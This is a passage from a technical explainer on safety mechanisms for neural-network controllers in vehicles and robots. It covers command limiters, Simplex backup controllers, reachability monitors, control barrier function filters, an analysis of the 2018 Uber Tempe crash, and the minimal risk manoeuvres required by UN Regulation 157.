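openpilot can accept such limits because a person handles emergencies. *Limitations*, another page of the documentation, warns that its steering may not avoid stopped vehicles, pedestrians, animals or construction barriers, and that the driver must be ready to correct it at all times. The same limits in a car without a driver would leave nobody to brake harder.

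IEC 61800-5-2, a standard for electric drives, defines two related functions for industrial motors. Safely-limited speed prevents a motor from exceeding a set speed, and safely-limited torque does the same for torque. A printing press can use the speed function to turn its rollers slowly while a worker cleans them with the guard open. Drives commonly measure the speed and begin stopping the motor if it passes the limit, whereas the limiter in a car only reduces the command and lets the car keep running.

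Limiting torque does not replace limiting speed, or vice versa. A slow motor can still crush a hand if its torque is high enough, and a small torque can produce a high speed if nothing resists it. A constant torque of 10 newton metres brings a freely turning rotor with a moment of inertia of 0.1 kg·m² to about 950 revolutions a minute within one second. A limit on the command restricts only the quantity the command controls, and other quantities can build up over time.

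### Keeping the limiter separate from the network

Mummadi and colleagues allow the program that switches to safe mode to run on the actuator control system, which also contains the network. This is convenient, but a memory fault or an overloaded processor could disable the program and the network at once. A programming error could also overwrite the limit, or other software could change the command after the limiter has checked it.

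openpilot separates the two. The driving model runs on one computer, and the safety code runs on a separate real-time board that connects this computer to the car. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* explains that a variable on this board determines whether control messages may reach the car's internal network. Turning on cruise control permits them, and pressing the brake always cancels the permission. The safety code does not need to know why the driving model wants to steer.

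The board also sends nothing after it powers up until other software selects a safety mode, according to the documentation of *opendbc*, the comma.ai project that contains the safety code. Release versions disable some modes, including one that allows all output.

A small limiter is much easier to test than a neural network. comma.ai runs unit tests for every supported car variant and requires them to execute every line of the safety code. It also checks the code against MISRA C, a set of programming rules for critical software. A test can confirm that the code enforces a limit of 2.5 m/s², but not that 2.5 m/s² is acceptable on an icy road.

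Separation also has to account for people who change the software. openpilot is open source, so anyone can alter the limits in their own copy. *Safety* prohibits modified versions from weakening the checks for excessive actuation. Versions that change the safety code must also pass all its tests and cannot use the openpilot name. comma.ai bans users who break these rules from its servers but cannot stop them from driving.

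The limiter should get its inputs, such as speed, from a source independent of the network, because an error in the network's speed estimate can raise the limit. It should also reject any command more than a few cycles old. If the driving computer freezes, its last command may be well within the limit, and the car will follow it for as long as the motor holds it. The system also needs a planned response to a rejected command, because a steering motor that suddenly receives nothing will let the wheels straighten in a bend.

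These deployed limits apply to every command, not just those after a failed robustness check. They can therefore limit the effects of errors that the check misses, like the pedestrian whom the network confidently labels as road surface, but only if the resulting command is large. A car could use both kinds of limit. For example, the separate board could enforce a limit of 2.5 m/s² if it has recently received a "robust" verdict and 1 m/s² otherwise. A broken check would then lead to the stricter limit.

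Bosch's design for replacing duplicate sensors with AI models also includes limiting logic, but the design has a separate fallback, so the limiter does not have to make the machine safe by itself.

### How a limit can take away necessary control

A limited command may be too weak to prevent an accident. A car braking from speed v at a constant deceleration b travels v²/(2b) before it stops. From 20 m/s, this is 67 metres at 3 m/s² and 25 metres at 8 m/s². If an obstacle is 25 metres ahead, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² just stops in time, while one limited to 3 m/s² hits it at almost 16 m/s (57 km/h). These distances do not include how far the car travels while the obstacle is being detected and brake pressure is building up.

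Small, steady errors that stay under the limit also take effect quickly. In a car travelling at 20 m/s, a sideways acceleration error of 0.3 m/s² shifts the car 1 metre sideways in 2.6 seconds, or 52 metres of travel. Few passengers would notice the acceleration at first.

The car's ability to recover also depends on its state when the limit takes effect. If it is already moving sideways at speed w, it drifts another w²/(2u_crit) before the sideways motion stops. With 0.85 m to the lane line and a limit of 1 m/s², w must be below 1.3 m/s. At a forward speed of 25 m/s, this means a heading error of less than 3 degrees. Halving the limit lowers the permitted sideways speed to 0.92 m/s and the heading error to about 2 degrees.

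These states make up the recoverable set, from which the machine can still reach safety with the commands available in safe mode. The calculation assumes the commands act in the right direction. If they come from a network that has just failed its check, the machine may not reach safety even from inside the set.

The loss is greater for machines that fall over or drift away unless a controller keeps correcting them. The simplest model of such a machine is

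x′ = ax + bu,

where x is the deviation from balance, x′ is its rate of change, and a and b are positive. Without a command, x grows exponentially. When x is positive, the strongest available correction is u = −u_crit, which gives x′ = ax − b·u_crit. The deviation shrinks only if this is negative, and the same argument holds for the other side, so the machine can recover only while

|x| < b·u_crit/a.

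Halving u_crit therefore halves the recoverable set.

For example, let x be the tilt of a two-wheeled robot in degrees, with a = 3 per second and b·u_crit = 30 degrees per second. The robot can recover from any tilt below 10 degrees. If it tilts by 6 degrees, full correction brings it upright in 0.3 seconds. But if a robustness check fails at that moment and the system halves the limit, the robot can recover only from tilts below 5 degrees. After t seconds the tilt is then at least 5 + e^(3t) degrees, which is about 25 degrees after one second. If the network's original command was correct, the robot falls only because of the limiter.

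A constant disturbance makes this worse. Suppose wind pushes the robot over at 10 degrees per second. Full correction can then overcome a tilt of (30 − 10)/3, or 6.7 degrees, in that direction. Half correction can overcome only (15 − 10)/3, or 1.7 degrees, a quarter as much. If the wind pushes at 15 degrees per second, half correction cannot return the robot to upright from any tilt in that direction.

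Delay also shrinks the recoverable set, because the tilt keeps growing until the correction starts. In this example, a delay of 0.1 seconds multiplies the tilt by 1.35. Without wind, the largest recoverable tilt drops from 10 to 7.4 degrees at the full limit and from 5 to 3.7 degrees at half the limit. An engineer setting u_crit for an unstable machine therefore has to make it large enough for the largest disturbance and delay the machine must survive, then check whether wrong commands of that size are acceptable.

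### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road with no crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo XC90 with a human operator who was supposed to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its findings in 2019.

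The car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). The system labelled her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object. It later switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" before labelling her a "bicycle" for about a second. Each time the label changed, the system discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the next lane instead of crossing in front of the car.

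At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, it determined that this was no longer possible and that a collision was imminent.

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation in which the car could avoid a collision only by braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing its deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. When the software detected an emergency, it suppressed emergency braking for one second so that the system could verify the hazard and calculate another path, or the operator could take over. The system did not alert the operator during that second.

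If the danger remained after that second, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed, but only if that could still prevent the collision. If it could not, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It did not brake hard merely to make a collision less severe.

In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator had been looking down until about a second before the collision, and phone records showed that she was streaming a television show. She turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h) and braked only afterwards.

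A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that the limit on the rate of change of braking mattered at least as much as the limit on braking force. At 1.2 seconds before the impact, the car was travelling at 19.3 m/s and was about 22 metres away. It covered almost 19 of those metres during the one-second delay. Without the delay, braking within both limits would have reduced the impact speed from 17 m/s to about 14 m/s. If the car had also been able to brake at the permitted 7 m/s² immediately, the impact speed would have been about 8 m/s.

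Local police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or 9 m/s², on that road. Stopping from 19.3 m/s at that rate takes about 21 metres, so braking that hard immediately could in theory have stopped the car just before it reached the pedestrian. But brakes take time to build up pressure, and a 0.2-second delay would have led to an impact at about 6 m/s. Slowing down would also have given her more time to leave the car's path.

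The standard Volvo had an automatic emergency braking system that could respond to pedestrians, but it was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake unit could not prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h).

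The simulation came from the manufacturer and assumed ideal sensors, so it probably favours the Volvo system. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also recreated the situation on a closed course with a dummy and a standard XC90. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably. In Volvo's simulation, braking began 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's system recognised the emergency. Most of the difference in outcome therefore came from how the two systems were allowed to respond.

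Uber told the investigators that it introduced the delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The concern was reasonable, because vehicles behind the car are a real risk. Uber's test cars had 37 recorded crashes and incidents in the 18 months before the crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the car while the automated system was driving. The figures do not show whether sudden braking caused any of these collisions.

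The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned movement may be reasonable in a system still under development, but concluded that preventing emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads. It also found that Uber had removed a layer of protection by switching off Volvo's system without replacing all its capabilities. Beyond these restrictions, it criticised the distracted operator, Uber's inadequate safety culture and the system's failure to anticipate people crossing outside crosswalks.

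When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it kept Volvo's emergency braking active and ran its own radars on a different frequency. It also gradually removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. Volvo's independent system, which had full braking power, now covered some emergencies that the main system might misjudge.

No robustness check triggered Uber's limits, but the changing labels suggest that small differences in the sensor data were changing the system's output. If a check had detected this and triggered a safe mode that limited braking to 3 m/s², a last-moment response would have been even weaker. Slowing down early would have helped far more. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away and travelling at 20 m/s. Braking at 3 m/s² would have stopped it within about 73 metres, even with the limit on how quickly braking could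 increase.

At that moment, the system had labelled the pedestrian as a vehicle in the next lane, so it had no specific reason to stop. A rule that brakes whenever a label changes might also cause many false alarms. But gentle braking does less harm than a mistaken emergency stop, and the deceleration needed to avoid a crash rises quickly. For this pedestrian, it rose from 3 m/s² at 3.9 seconds before impact to more than 8 m/s² at 1.2 seconds.

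### When a magnitude limit is enough

A limit on the control signal is adequate if any command within it is harmless for as long as the network might repeat it, the machine stays stable without strong corrections, and no emergency requires a larger command. A car moving through a car park at 1 m/s nearly meets these conditions, because it is stable and can stop within 17 centimetres when braking at 3 m/s². However, a steady wrong steering command will eventually steer it into a parked car unless something else applies the brake.

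The lane-following car at 25 m/s fails the first condition within a few seconds and the third whenever someone steps into the road. Reducing speed helps with both. Slowing from 20 m/s to 10 cuts the stopping distance from 67 metres to 17 when braking at 3 m/s², and the car needs only a quarter of the sideways acceleration to follow the same bend. The system can also restrict steering and acceleration while leaving full braking available, if an independent sensor confirms the obstacle before a hard stop. A machine that still depends on large, correct commands after these changes, such as the balancing robot, needs a backup controller that can supply them.

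## Replacing or correcting the AI's commands

A backup controller can keep the balancing robot upright only if it takes over while it can still prevent a fall. Another option is to leave the network in control and correct only the commands that would lead to danger.

### The Simplex architecture

Engineers have switched between controllers in this way since the 1990s, using a design called the Simplex architecture. It was originally meant to test new controllers safely on critical machines. An advanced controller, here the neural network, normally issues the commands. A backup controller is simple enough for engineers to prove that it will keep the machine safe if it takes over in certain states, called its recoverable set. A monitor switches to the backup before the machine leaves that set. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues compare this to a driving instructor's car with a second steering wheel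 and second brakes, in which the student may drive as long as the instructor can step in (*On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*). Aviation has a standard for such designs.

The recoverable set is smaller than the set of states in which no accident has happened yet. A car travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall 10 metres away has not crashed yet, but no controller can stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to switch at the edge of the recoverable set.

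The monitor has to look at least one control cycle ahead to tell whether a command would take the machine over that edge. *Neural Simplex Architecture* describes several ways to do this. The monitor can simulate one cycle and check where the machine ends up or, if the machine's behaviour is uncertain, compute every state it might reach in that time. Engineers can also shrink the recoverable set in advance by the furthest the machine can move in one cycle, so that the monitor only has to check the current state.

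### How early a car has to brake

Suppose the backup controller does nothing but brake in a straight line. If the car travels at speed v, the brakes take effect after a delay T, and the deceleration is then b, the car needs a distance of

vT + v²/(2b)

to stop. At 20 m/s, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², this is 6 + 33.3 metres. The monitor must therefore switch while the obstacle is still at least 39 metres away.

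| Speed | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Latest switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 3 m | 8.3 m | 11.3 m |
| 20 m/s | 6 m | 33.3 m | 39.3 m |
| 30 m/s | 9 m | 75 m | 84 m |

These distances assume that the car keeps a constant speed during the delay. If the network's last command accelerates the car at 3 m/s² until the brakes respond, the car needs 42.5 metres instead of 39.3. A monitor that checks 20 times a second can also be one cycle late, which adds another metre.

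The assumed braking rate matters more. If the road is wet and the tyres provide only 4 m/s², a car that switches at 39.3 metres hits the obstacle at 11.5 m/s (42 km/h). Engineers could always assume 4 m/s², but the monitor would then switch at 56 metres even on a dry road, and the backup would often brake for obstacles that the network was about to handle correctly. Every Simplex design involves this trade-off, because overestimating the recoverable set is dangerous and underestimating it takes control away from the network unnecessarily.

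### Triggers based on the machine's state and on the network

The distance rule and the robustness check can each trigger the backup when the other does not, because the rule does not use the network's output and the check does not use the car's position or speed. If low sun makes the check fail on an empty road, the distance rule does not trigger the backup. If the network confidently labels a pedestrian as road surface, the check passes, but a laser sensor can still detect something 39 metres ahead.

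A robustness check also doesn't show whether the backup still has time to act. Suppose the check first fails when the car is 30 metres from an obstacle and travelling at 20 m/s. The backup brakes at 6 m/s² after a 0.3-second delay, and the car hits the obstacle at 10.6 m/s (38 km/h). The check correctly failed, but the backup needed to take over about 9 metres earlier to avoid the collision.

One way to combine the triggers is to let the distance rule apply at all times and use the robustness check to react earlier.

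| | Check passes | Check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle well beyond the stopping distance | The network drives | The car slows down in restricted mode |
| Obstacle at the stopping distance | The backup brakes | The backup brakes |

The distance rule keeps the car inside the backup's recoverable set, so the backup can still stop the car whenever the check fails.

The verdict can also change the distance rule. If a certificate shows that no small change to the image could make the network accelerate the car, the monitor can use the 39.3 metres from the table. If the check fails, the monitor has to allow for full acceleration during the delay and use 42.5 metres.

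This combination still lacks experimental support. In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) name uncertainty estimates, detectors for unfamiliar inputs and defences against adversarial examples as possible extra triggers but did not test them.

### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues, from the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies in Pisa and a related company, built two Simplex systems. They first reported the work in a September 2025 preprint, *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. The journal version reports the same experiments, so it is not independent evidence.

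The first machine is a Furuta pendulum. A motor turns a horizontal arm, and a pole swings freely at the end of the arm. The controller has to keep the pole upright by moving the arm. The advanced controller is a small neural network with 769 parameters, trained in simulation. The backup is a standard linear controller.

No simple formula gives the recoverable set here, so Nesti and colleagues estimated it. Four numbers describe the machine's state: the angles of the arm and the pole, and the speeds at which they change. If x lists the deviations of these numbers from perfect balance, the monitor calculates

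V = xᵀPx,

where an optimisation program chooses the matrix P so that the region V < 1 is as large as possible while the backup can still recover from every state in it. The monitor switches to the backup when V reaches 1 and returns control to the network when V falls below 0.1.

To test this estimate, the researchers simulated the backup from many points on the edge of the region and varied the model's parameters by 5%. They found no state from which the backup failed, but they acknowledge that such sampling cannot prove that none exists.

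In the experiment, someone pushed the pendulum while the network was in control. The network moved it towards instability, so the monitor switched to the backup, which brought the pole back to balance before the network resumed control. This shows that the mechanism works, but Nesti and colleagues do not report how many pushes they tried or how often the backup succeeded.

Their monitor also departed from the theory by checking the current state instead of the predicted next one, so a very bad command could in principle take the pendulum out of the recoverable set before the monitor detected the problem. Nesti and colleagues explain that computing time was limited and that this never happened in their tests.

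Calculating V took less than half a microsecond, whereas a robustness check with 50 noisy copies of an image would take about 55 milliseconds on the graphics card in the earlier example. The network's complete response, including communication between the two parts of the computer, took up to 3.98 milliseconds in 10,000 measurements. The control cycle lasts 4 milliseconds, so the network could realistically respond too late, and the monitor switches when the network's message is missing.

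The second machine is a four-wheeled rover that drives along a corridor. A neural network sets its speed and direction from three laser distances, measured straight ahead and 45 degrees to each side. The monitor uses the same distances to define three zones around the rover. It limits the speed to 1.5 m/s when an obstacle is in the outer zone and to 1 m/s when one is in the middle zone. When an obstacle is in the inner zone, the monitor stops the rover until a person confirms that it may continue. The outer and middle zones therefore work as limiters, and only the inner zone replaces the network's command entirely.

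Nesti and colleagues tested the rover in four ways.

- They sent it towards a wall or obstacle at close to its top speed of 3 m/s, and the zones stopped it without a collision.
- They let it drive a course of about 20 metres with two turns, which it completed without a safety stop.
- They threw a cardboard box in front of it, and the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle.
- They doubled the network's speed commands to imitate a cyberattack. The rover swerved more and entered the outer zones several times, but reached the end without a safety stop.

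The last result comes from one successful run, which does not show that the side zones are large enough for a speed of 2 m/s. The researchers kept these zones small because the corridor is only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many unnecessary stops. They justified this by the network's normal maximum speed of 1 m/s, but the simulated attack doubled that speed.

### Predicting the reachable states

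A monitor can predict during operation where the machine might go, instead of estimating a recoverable set in advance. It computes the reachable set, which contains every state the machine could be in after a given time.

Suppose a car's speed is between 19.8 and 20.2 m/s, and its acceleration may vary between −1 and 1 m/s². After half a second, it has travelled between 9.8 and 10.2 metres. After two seconds, the range is 37.6 to 42.4 metres. If any position in the range overlaps an obstacle, the monitor gives control to the backup.

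Musau and colleagues use such predictions in a one-tenth-scale racing car. In each cycle, the monitor computes a chain of boxes that together contain every position the car could reach if the network's current command stayed the same. It starts with coarse boxes and refines them for as long as the cycle allows. Even the coarsest boxes contain every reachable state, so running out of time leads to false alarms rather than missed collisions.

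The method works without any analysis of the network. Musau and colleagues tested it on controllers that steer using either camera images or laser distance measurements, which they had trained on a track without obstacles. The method requires a map of the surroundings, stationary obstacles and an accurate model of the car. Their model is accurate only up to about 5 m/s.

A monitor that predicts only one second ahead can miss a collision that braking can no longer prevent. A full-size car at 20 m/s covers 20 metres in that second but needs 33 metres to stop when braking at 6 m/s². The monitor has to predict further ahead or also check that the predicted states lie inside the backup's recoverable set.

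### Several backup controllers

Jäger and colleagues did most of the prediction for their delivery robot before deployment. The robot has to stay within a metre of its path. They divided its possible position and heading errors into cells. For each cell and each range of path curvature, a program checked whether the backup always brings the robot back without leaving the permitted strip. This took about 100 minutes per backup on a laptop. During operation, the monitor only looks up which cells are recoverable for the curvature ahead. The lookup took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at most, in a 50-millisecond cycle.

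The robot has two backups. A cautious one drives at 1 m/s and can recover from more states, while a fast one drives at 1.5 m/s and can return the robot to its path sooner. The network may stay in control as long as at least one of them could recover the robot from the predicted next state. During a recovery, the monitor can also switch from the cautious backup to the fast one.

Jäger and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs per configuration, reversing the steering for three seconds in each run. With both backups, the monitor intervened when the robot was on average 0.44 metres from its path, compared with 0.41 for the cautious backup alone and 0.39 for the fast one. The gain is only a few centimetres, and the advanced controller drove more slowly in the runs with the cautious backup alone. The robot never left the permitted strip.

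Looking one cycle ahead was enough in simulation, because the robot behaved exactly as the monitor's model predicted, but it was not enough on the physical robot. The table combines results from circular paths with three curvatures and gives the number of times the robot left the strip, followed by the number of interventions.

| Prediction | Cautious backup | Fast backup | Both backups |
|---|---|---|---|
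| 1 cycle (0.05 s) | 10 of 16 | 9 of 20 | 8 of 12 |
| 5 cycles (0.25 s) | 13 of 24 | 14 of 18 | 9 of 16 |
| 10 cycles (0.5 s) | 0 of 41 | 0 of 45 | 3 of 43 |
| 15 cycles (0.75 s) | 0 of 25 | 0 of 21 | 0 of 24 |

When the model predicted only one cycle ahead, the robot strayed up to 11 metres from its path. The model left out effects such as wheel slip and motor response time, and a longer prediction compensates for them. But the researchers found the necessary length by trial, so the proof no longer covers the robot's actual behaviour. Even 24 interventions without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 12%.

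At 10 cycles, only the combination of both backups failed. Jäger and colleagues attribute these failures to direct switches to the fast backup during a recovery. A second backup can therefore add a new source of error, because each switch relies on the same imperfect model.

In a final test, a neural network that had learned from a human driver steered the robot along an urban route, with a prediction horizon of 12 cycles. In three runs, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. Excluding the start and end of the route, the monitor intervened about once per run, for about a second at most.

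### Checking a backup that nobody has verified

Simplex normally requires a backup with a proven recoverable set, which is hard to obtain for complicated machines. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) avoids this requirement by checking the backup's plan in every control cycle.

1. The advanced controller proposes its next command.
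2. The backup extends this command to a complete sequence that should end in a safe state.
3. A decision module simulates the sequence and checks that the machine stays safe throughout and afterwards.
4. If the sequence passes, the module stores it and sends its first command to the machine.
5. If the sequence fails or the check takes too long, the module sends the next command from the last sequence that passed.

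Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s towards an obstacle 50 metres away, each cycle lasts half a second, and the brakes work without delay. The network proposes to keep the speed for one cycle, and the backup adds braking at 6 m/s² until the car stops. The car would travel 10 metres before braking and 33.3 metres while braking, so it would stop before the obstacle and the sequence passes. In the next cycle, the obstacle is 40 metres away and the network proposes the same speed. The car would again need 43.3 metres to stop, so the module rejects the proposal and carries out the stored braking. The car stops 6.7 metres before the obstacle.

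Mehmood and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe whatever the two controllers do, because a safe sequence is always stored. The proof requires a safe sequence at the start, an accurate model of the machine and a decision module that never accepts an unsafe sequence. A module that rejects everything would also meet that last requirement, so the paper also proves that the network keeps full control if a safe recovery is always possible after its commands and the backup and the module always recognise it.

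The main experiment simulates groups of F-16s flying towards one another from the edge of a circle. The advanced controller sends each aircraft straight across, so they would all meet in the middle. The backup uses neural networks that imitate ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft whose original decision table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. These networks are designed for two aircraft that turn immediately, but the simulation has more than two, and an F-16 has to roll before it can turn.

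Mehmood and colleagues first let the networks avoid collisions on their own and then added the decision module, which required a separation of 1,500 feet (457 metres). In aviation, a separation of less than 500 feet counts as a near collision.

| Aircraft | Closest distance with the networks alone | Closest distance with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
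| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

The networks kept four aircraft much further apart than necessary and sent them on long detours. The decision module let them fly closer to their intended routes. When there were 15 aircraft, they circled the centre as if at a roundabout, although nobody had programmed this.

These results come from a simulation in which the decision module knows exactly how each aircraft will move. With wind or measurement errors, it would have to check every state the aircraft could reach. Mehmood and colleagues did this for seven simple simulated robots in about two milliseconds, but they did not try it with the F-16 model, which has 16 variables per aircraft.

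Computing time is another obstacle. Their laptop simulates one aircraft about 55 times faster than it flies. Simulating 15 in turn cuts that to less than four times, so in the two seconds between decisions the laptop can simulate only about seven seconds of flight. If a result is late, the aircraft stay safe by following the stored sequence, but the advanced controller no longer controls them.

### Retraining the network after a mistake

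In the original Simplex design, the backup stayed in control until a person re-enabled the advanced controller. *Neural Simplex Architecture* describes a system that returns control automatically and retrains the network while the backup is active. The training program adds each rejected command to the network's training data with a large penalty.

In one simulation, a small rover had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, it needed 0.2 metres to brake. The monitor added a safety distance of 0.2 metres, plus 0.01 metres to account for gaps between the sensors, so the backup took over if the next command would bring the rover closer than 0.41 metres to an obstacle. The network regained control once the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 metres away.

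The researchers started the rover 10,000 times, and the backup had to intervene in 456 runs. They then tested the network from 1,000 starting points without the backup, before and after the retraining.

| Result in 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After about 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Proposed an unrecoverable command | 100 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

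These updates improved the network more than three million additional steps of ordinary training did. However, the obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the gain may be smaller in an unfamiliar area. The monitor is still needed because eight failures remained after the updates.

A simulated insulin pump is a harder case for a backup. If the network delivers too much insulin, no later command can remove it, and the backup can only turn the pump off. The monitor therefore has to reject a dose before the pump delivers it. The researchers deliberately used a poorly trained network, and the backup intervened in 250 of the first 400 runs. After the network was retrained during those runs, the backup did not have to intervene in any of the remaining 9,600.

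The penalty proved essential in a separate test with a balancing pole. The researchers trained some networks only on the safe commands that had replaced the dangerous ones. These networks proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while networks that had received penalties never did. A network trained behind a safety mechanism can come to depend on it unless the training also records which commands the mechanism rejected.

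All the safety guarantees in this design assume that the monitor knows the machine's full state. On a real rover, the monitor has to estimate part of that state from sensor readings, which can be wrong.

### Safety filters

A safety filter leaves the network in control and changes a command only as much as safety requires. Many filters use a control barrier function, written h, which is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe region. For a car driving towards an obstacle at distance d, a suitable function is

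h = d − v²/(2b),

the distance that would remain if the car braked now at b. The car stays safe as long as h does not fall below zero.

The filter achieves this by limiting how fast h may fall. Near the edge, h may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. As a formula, the rate of change h′ must satisfy

h′ ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive number that the engineers choose. If h always obeys this rule, it can approach zero but never go below it.

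To turn the rule into a limit on braking, let u be the commanded deceleration, so that a negative u accelerates the car. The distance changes at the rate −v and the speed at the rate −u. Therefore

h′ = −v + vu/b.

Inserting this into the rule and solving for u gives, for a moving car,

u ≥ b(1 − γh/v).

If the network brakes at least this hard, the filter leaves its command unchanged. Otherwise, the filter raises the braking to this value. For a car at 20 m/s with b = 6 m/s², the rule gives the following minimum braking.

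| Distance | h | γ = 0.5 per second | γ = 2 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 66.7 m | −4 m/s² | −34 m/s² |
| 60 m | 26.7 m | 2 m/s² | −10 m/s² |
| 40 m | 6.7 m | 5 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 33.3 m | 0 m | 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² |

A negative value means that the car may accelerate. With γ = 0.5, the filter starts to require braking at 73 metres and increases it gradually, while with γ = 2, braking starts at 43 metres and is more abrupt. In Simplex, the network could keep the car's speed constant until the switch at 39 metres, and the backup would then apply the full 6 m/s². To allow for the same 0.3-second delay, the filter can subtract from d the 6 metres the car travels in that time.

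In this example, the filter never requires more than b as long as h is not negative, so the brakes can always carry out the command. When a filter has several constraints, there may be no command that satisfies them all, for example if a cyclist on the left requires the car to steer right and a barrier on the right requires it to steer left. Jäger and colleagues list this as a weakness of safety filters, along with the computing time for complicated machines. They also warn that small fluctuations near the edge of the safe region can switch the correction on and off rapidly.

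A system can also mix the network's and backup's commands, giving the backup more weight as danger approaches. This avoids abrupt switches, but averaging two safe commands can produce an unsafe one. If the network steers a car left around an obstacle and the backup steers it right, equal weights send the car straight into the obstacle.

### When the distance is wrong

The braking rule can allow a collision if the distance it uses is wrong. Suppose a perception network reports every distance as 10 metres longer than it is. When the car reaches the obstacle, the filter still uses a distance of 10 metres. At that distance, the rule allows speeds of up to 11 m/s (39 km/h), so the car can hit the obstacle at that speed while h stays positive. If the network misses the obstacle completely, d is the distance to the next object it detects, and the filter may not brake at all.

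The same error defeats a Simplex monitor that receives its distances from the network. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that perception errors pass into the description of the surroundings that later checks rely on. They recommend that perception software report "unknown" when a result is uncertain, instead of passing it on as fact. A filter could then use the last confirmed distance minus the distance the car has travelled since, but this works only if the obstacle isn't moving towards the car.

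The Sant'Anna group avoided the problem by giving the rover's monitor only laser distances instead of camera images, since laser distances do not need a neural network to interpret them. A laser sensor can also fail, but a shadow or an unusual pattern on the road is much less likely to mislead it in the same way as the camera network.

If the filter has to rely on a network, a robustness check can bound the error that small changes to the image cause. Suppose the check guarantees that no image change within the certified radius moves the estimated distance by more than 2 metres. The filter can then subtract 2 metres from d, which in the example with γ = 0.5 raises the minimum braking by 0.3 m/s². If the check fails, the filter has no such bound and needs a distance from another source. The correction does not help with the pedestrian in dark clothes, because the network misses her in the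 original image and in every slightly changed copy.

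## Safe modes in automated road vehicles

A fallback that brakes the car must also determine where the car should stop and what steers it there. On a motorway, these choices depend on the traffic behind, whether a driver is available, and how much of the car's perception still works.

### From reduced speed to a standstill

An automated car can respond to a problem in up to four stages. It first restricts itself, for example by driving more slowly or no longer overtaking. It then asks the driver, if there is one, to take over. If nobody responds, or the car has no driver, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stop. The stopped state is called the minimal risk condition. A car with a serious fault may skip the earlier stages and start braking at once.

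The name of that final state, "minimal risk condition", suggests more safety than the car can provide. The British standards body BSI first defined it in *Minimal risk condition* (2020) as a state in which "the likelihood of a collision is minimised". Five months later, BSI changed this to a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. A car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway fits the second definition but hardly the first. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) also finds the term ambiguous, and explains it as basically where a vehicle stops and what it does while stopped.

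For a robustness check, the first stage is the most useful because false alarms do little harm there. In the earlier example with correlated errors, the check raises six false alarms an hour. Slowing down that often is a nuisance, but stopping that often on a motorway would probably cause more crashes than the check prevents.

### The rules in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) gives exact figures for most of this sequence. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version took effect in January 2021 and allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. The 2023 text allows up to 130 km/h. Above 60 km/h, the system must be able to change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre ("minimum risk manoeuvre" in the regulation).

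1. The system recognises that it has to hand over. For an event it knows about in advance, such as the end of the motorway, it must ask the driver early enough that the car could still stop before that point. For an unexpected event, such as missing lane markings, or for a failure, it must ask immediately.
2. The system keeps driving while it waits. It may slow down, but it may not stop the car unless the situation requires it. After 4 seconds at the latest, the request must become more insistent and include a signal the driver can feel.
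3. If the driver does not take over, the minimal risk manoeuvre starts no earlier than 10 seconds after the request began. After a severe failure, it may start at once.
4. The car switches on its hazard lights and brakes, aiming for no more than 4.0 m/s². It may brake harder for very short periods, for instance to get the driver's attention, or after a severe failure.
5. Once the car has stopped, the system switches itself off. The car may not drive away without manual input, and the driver cannot reactivate the system until the next engine start.

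The 10-second wait is a minimum, so a manufacturer can give the driver longer. Even the minimum greatly increases the stopping distance. The table assumes the car keeps its speed during the wait and then brakes at 4 m/s².

| Speed | Distance in 10 seconds | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 90 km/h | 250 m | 78 m | 328 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

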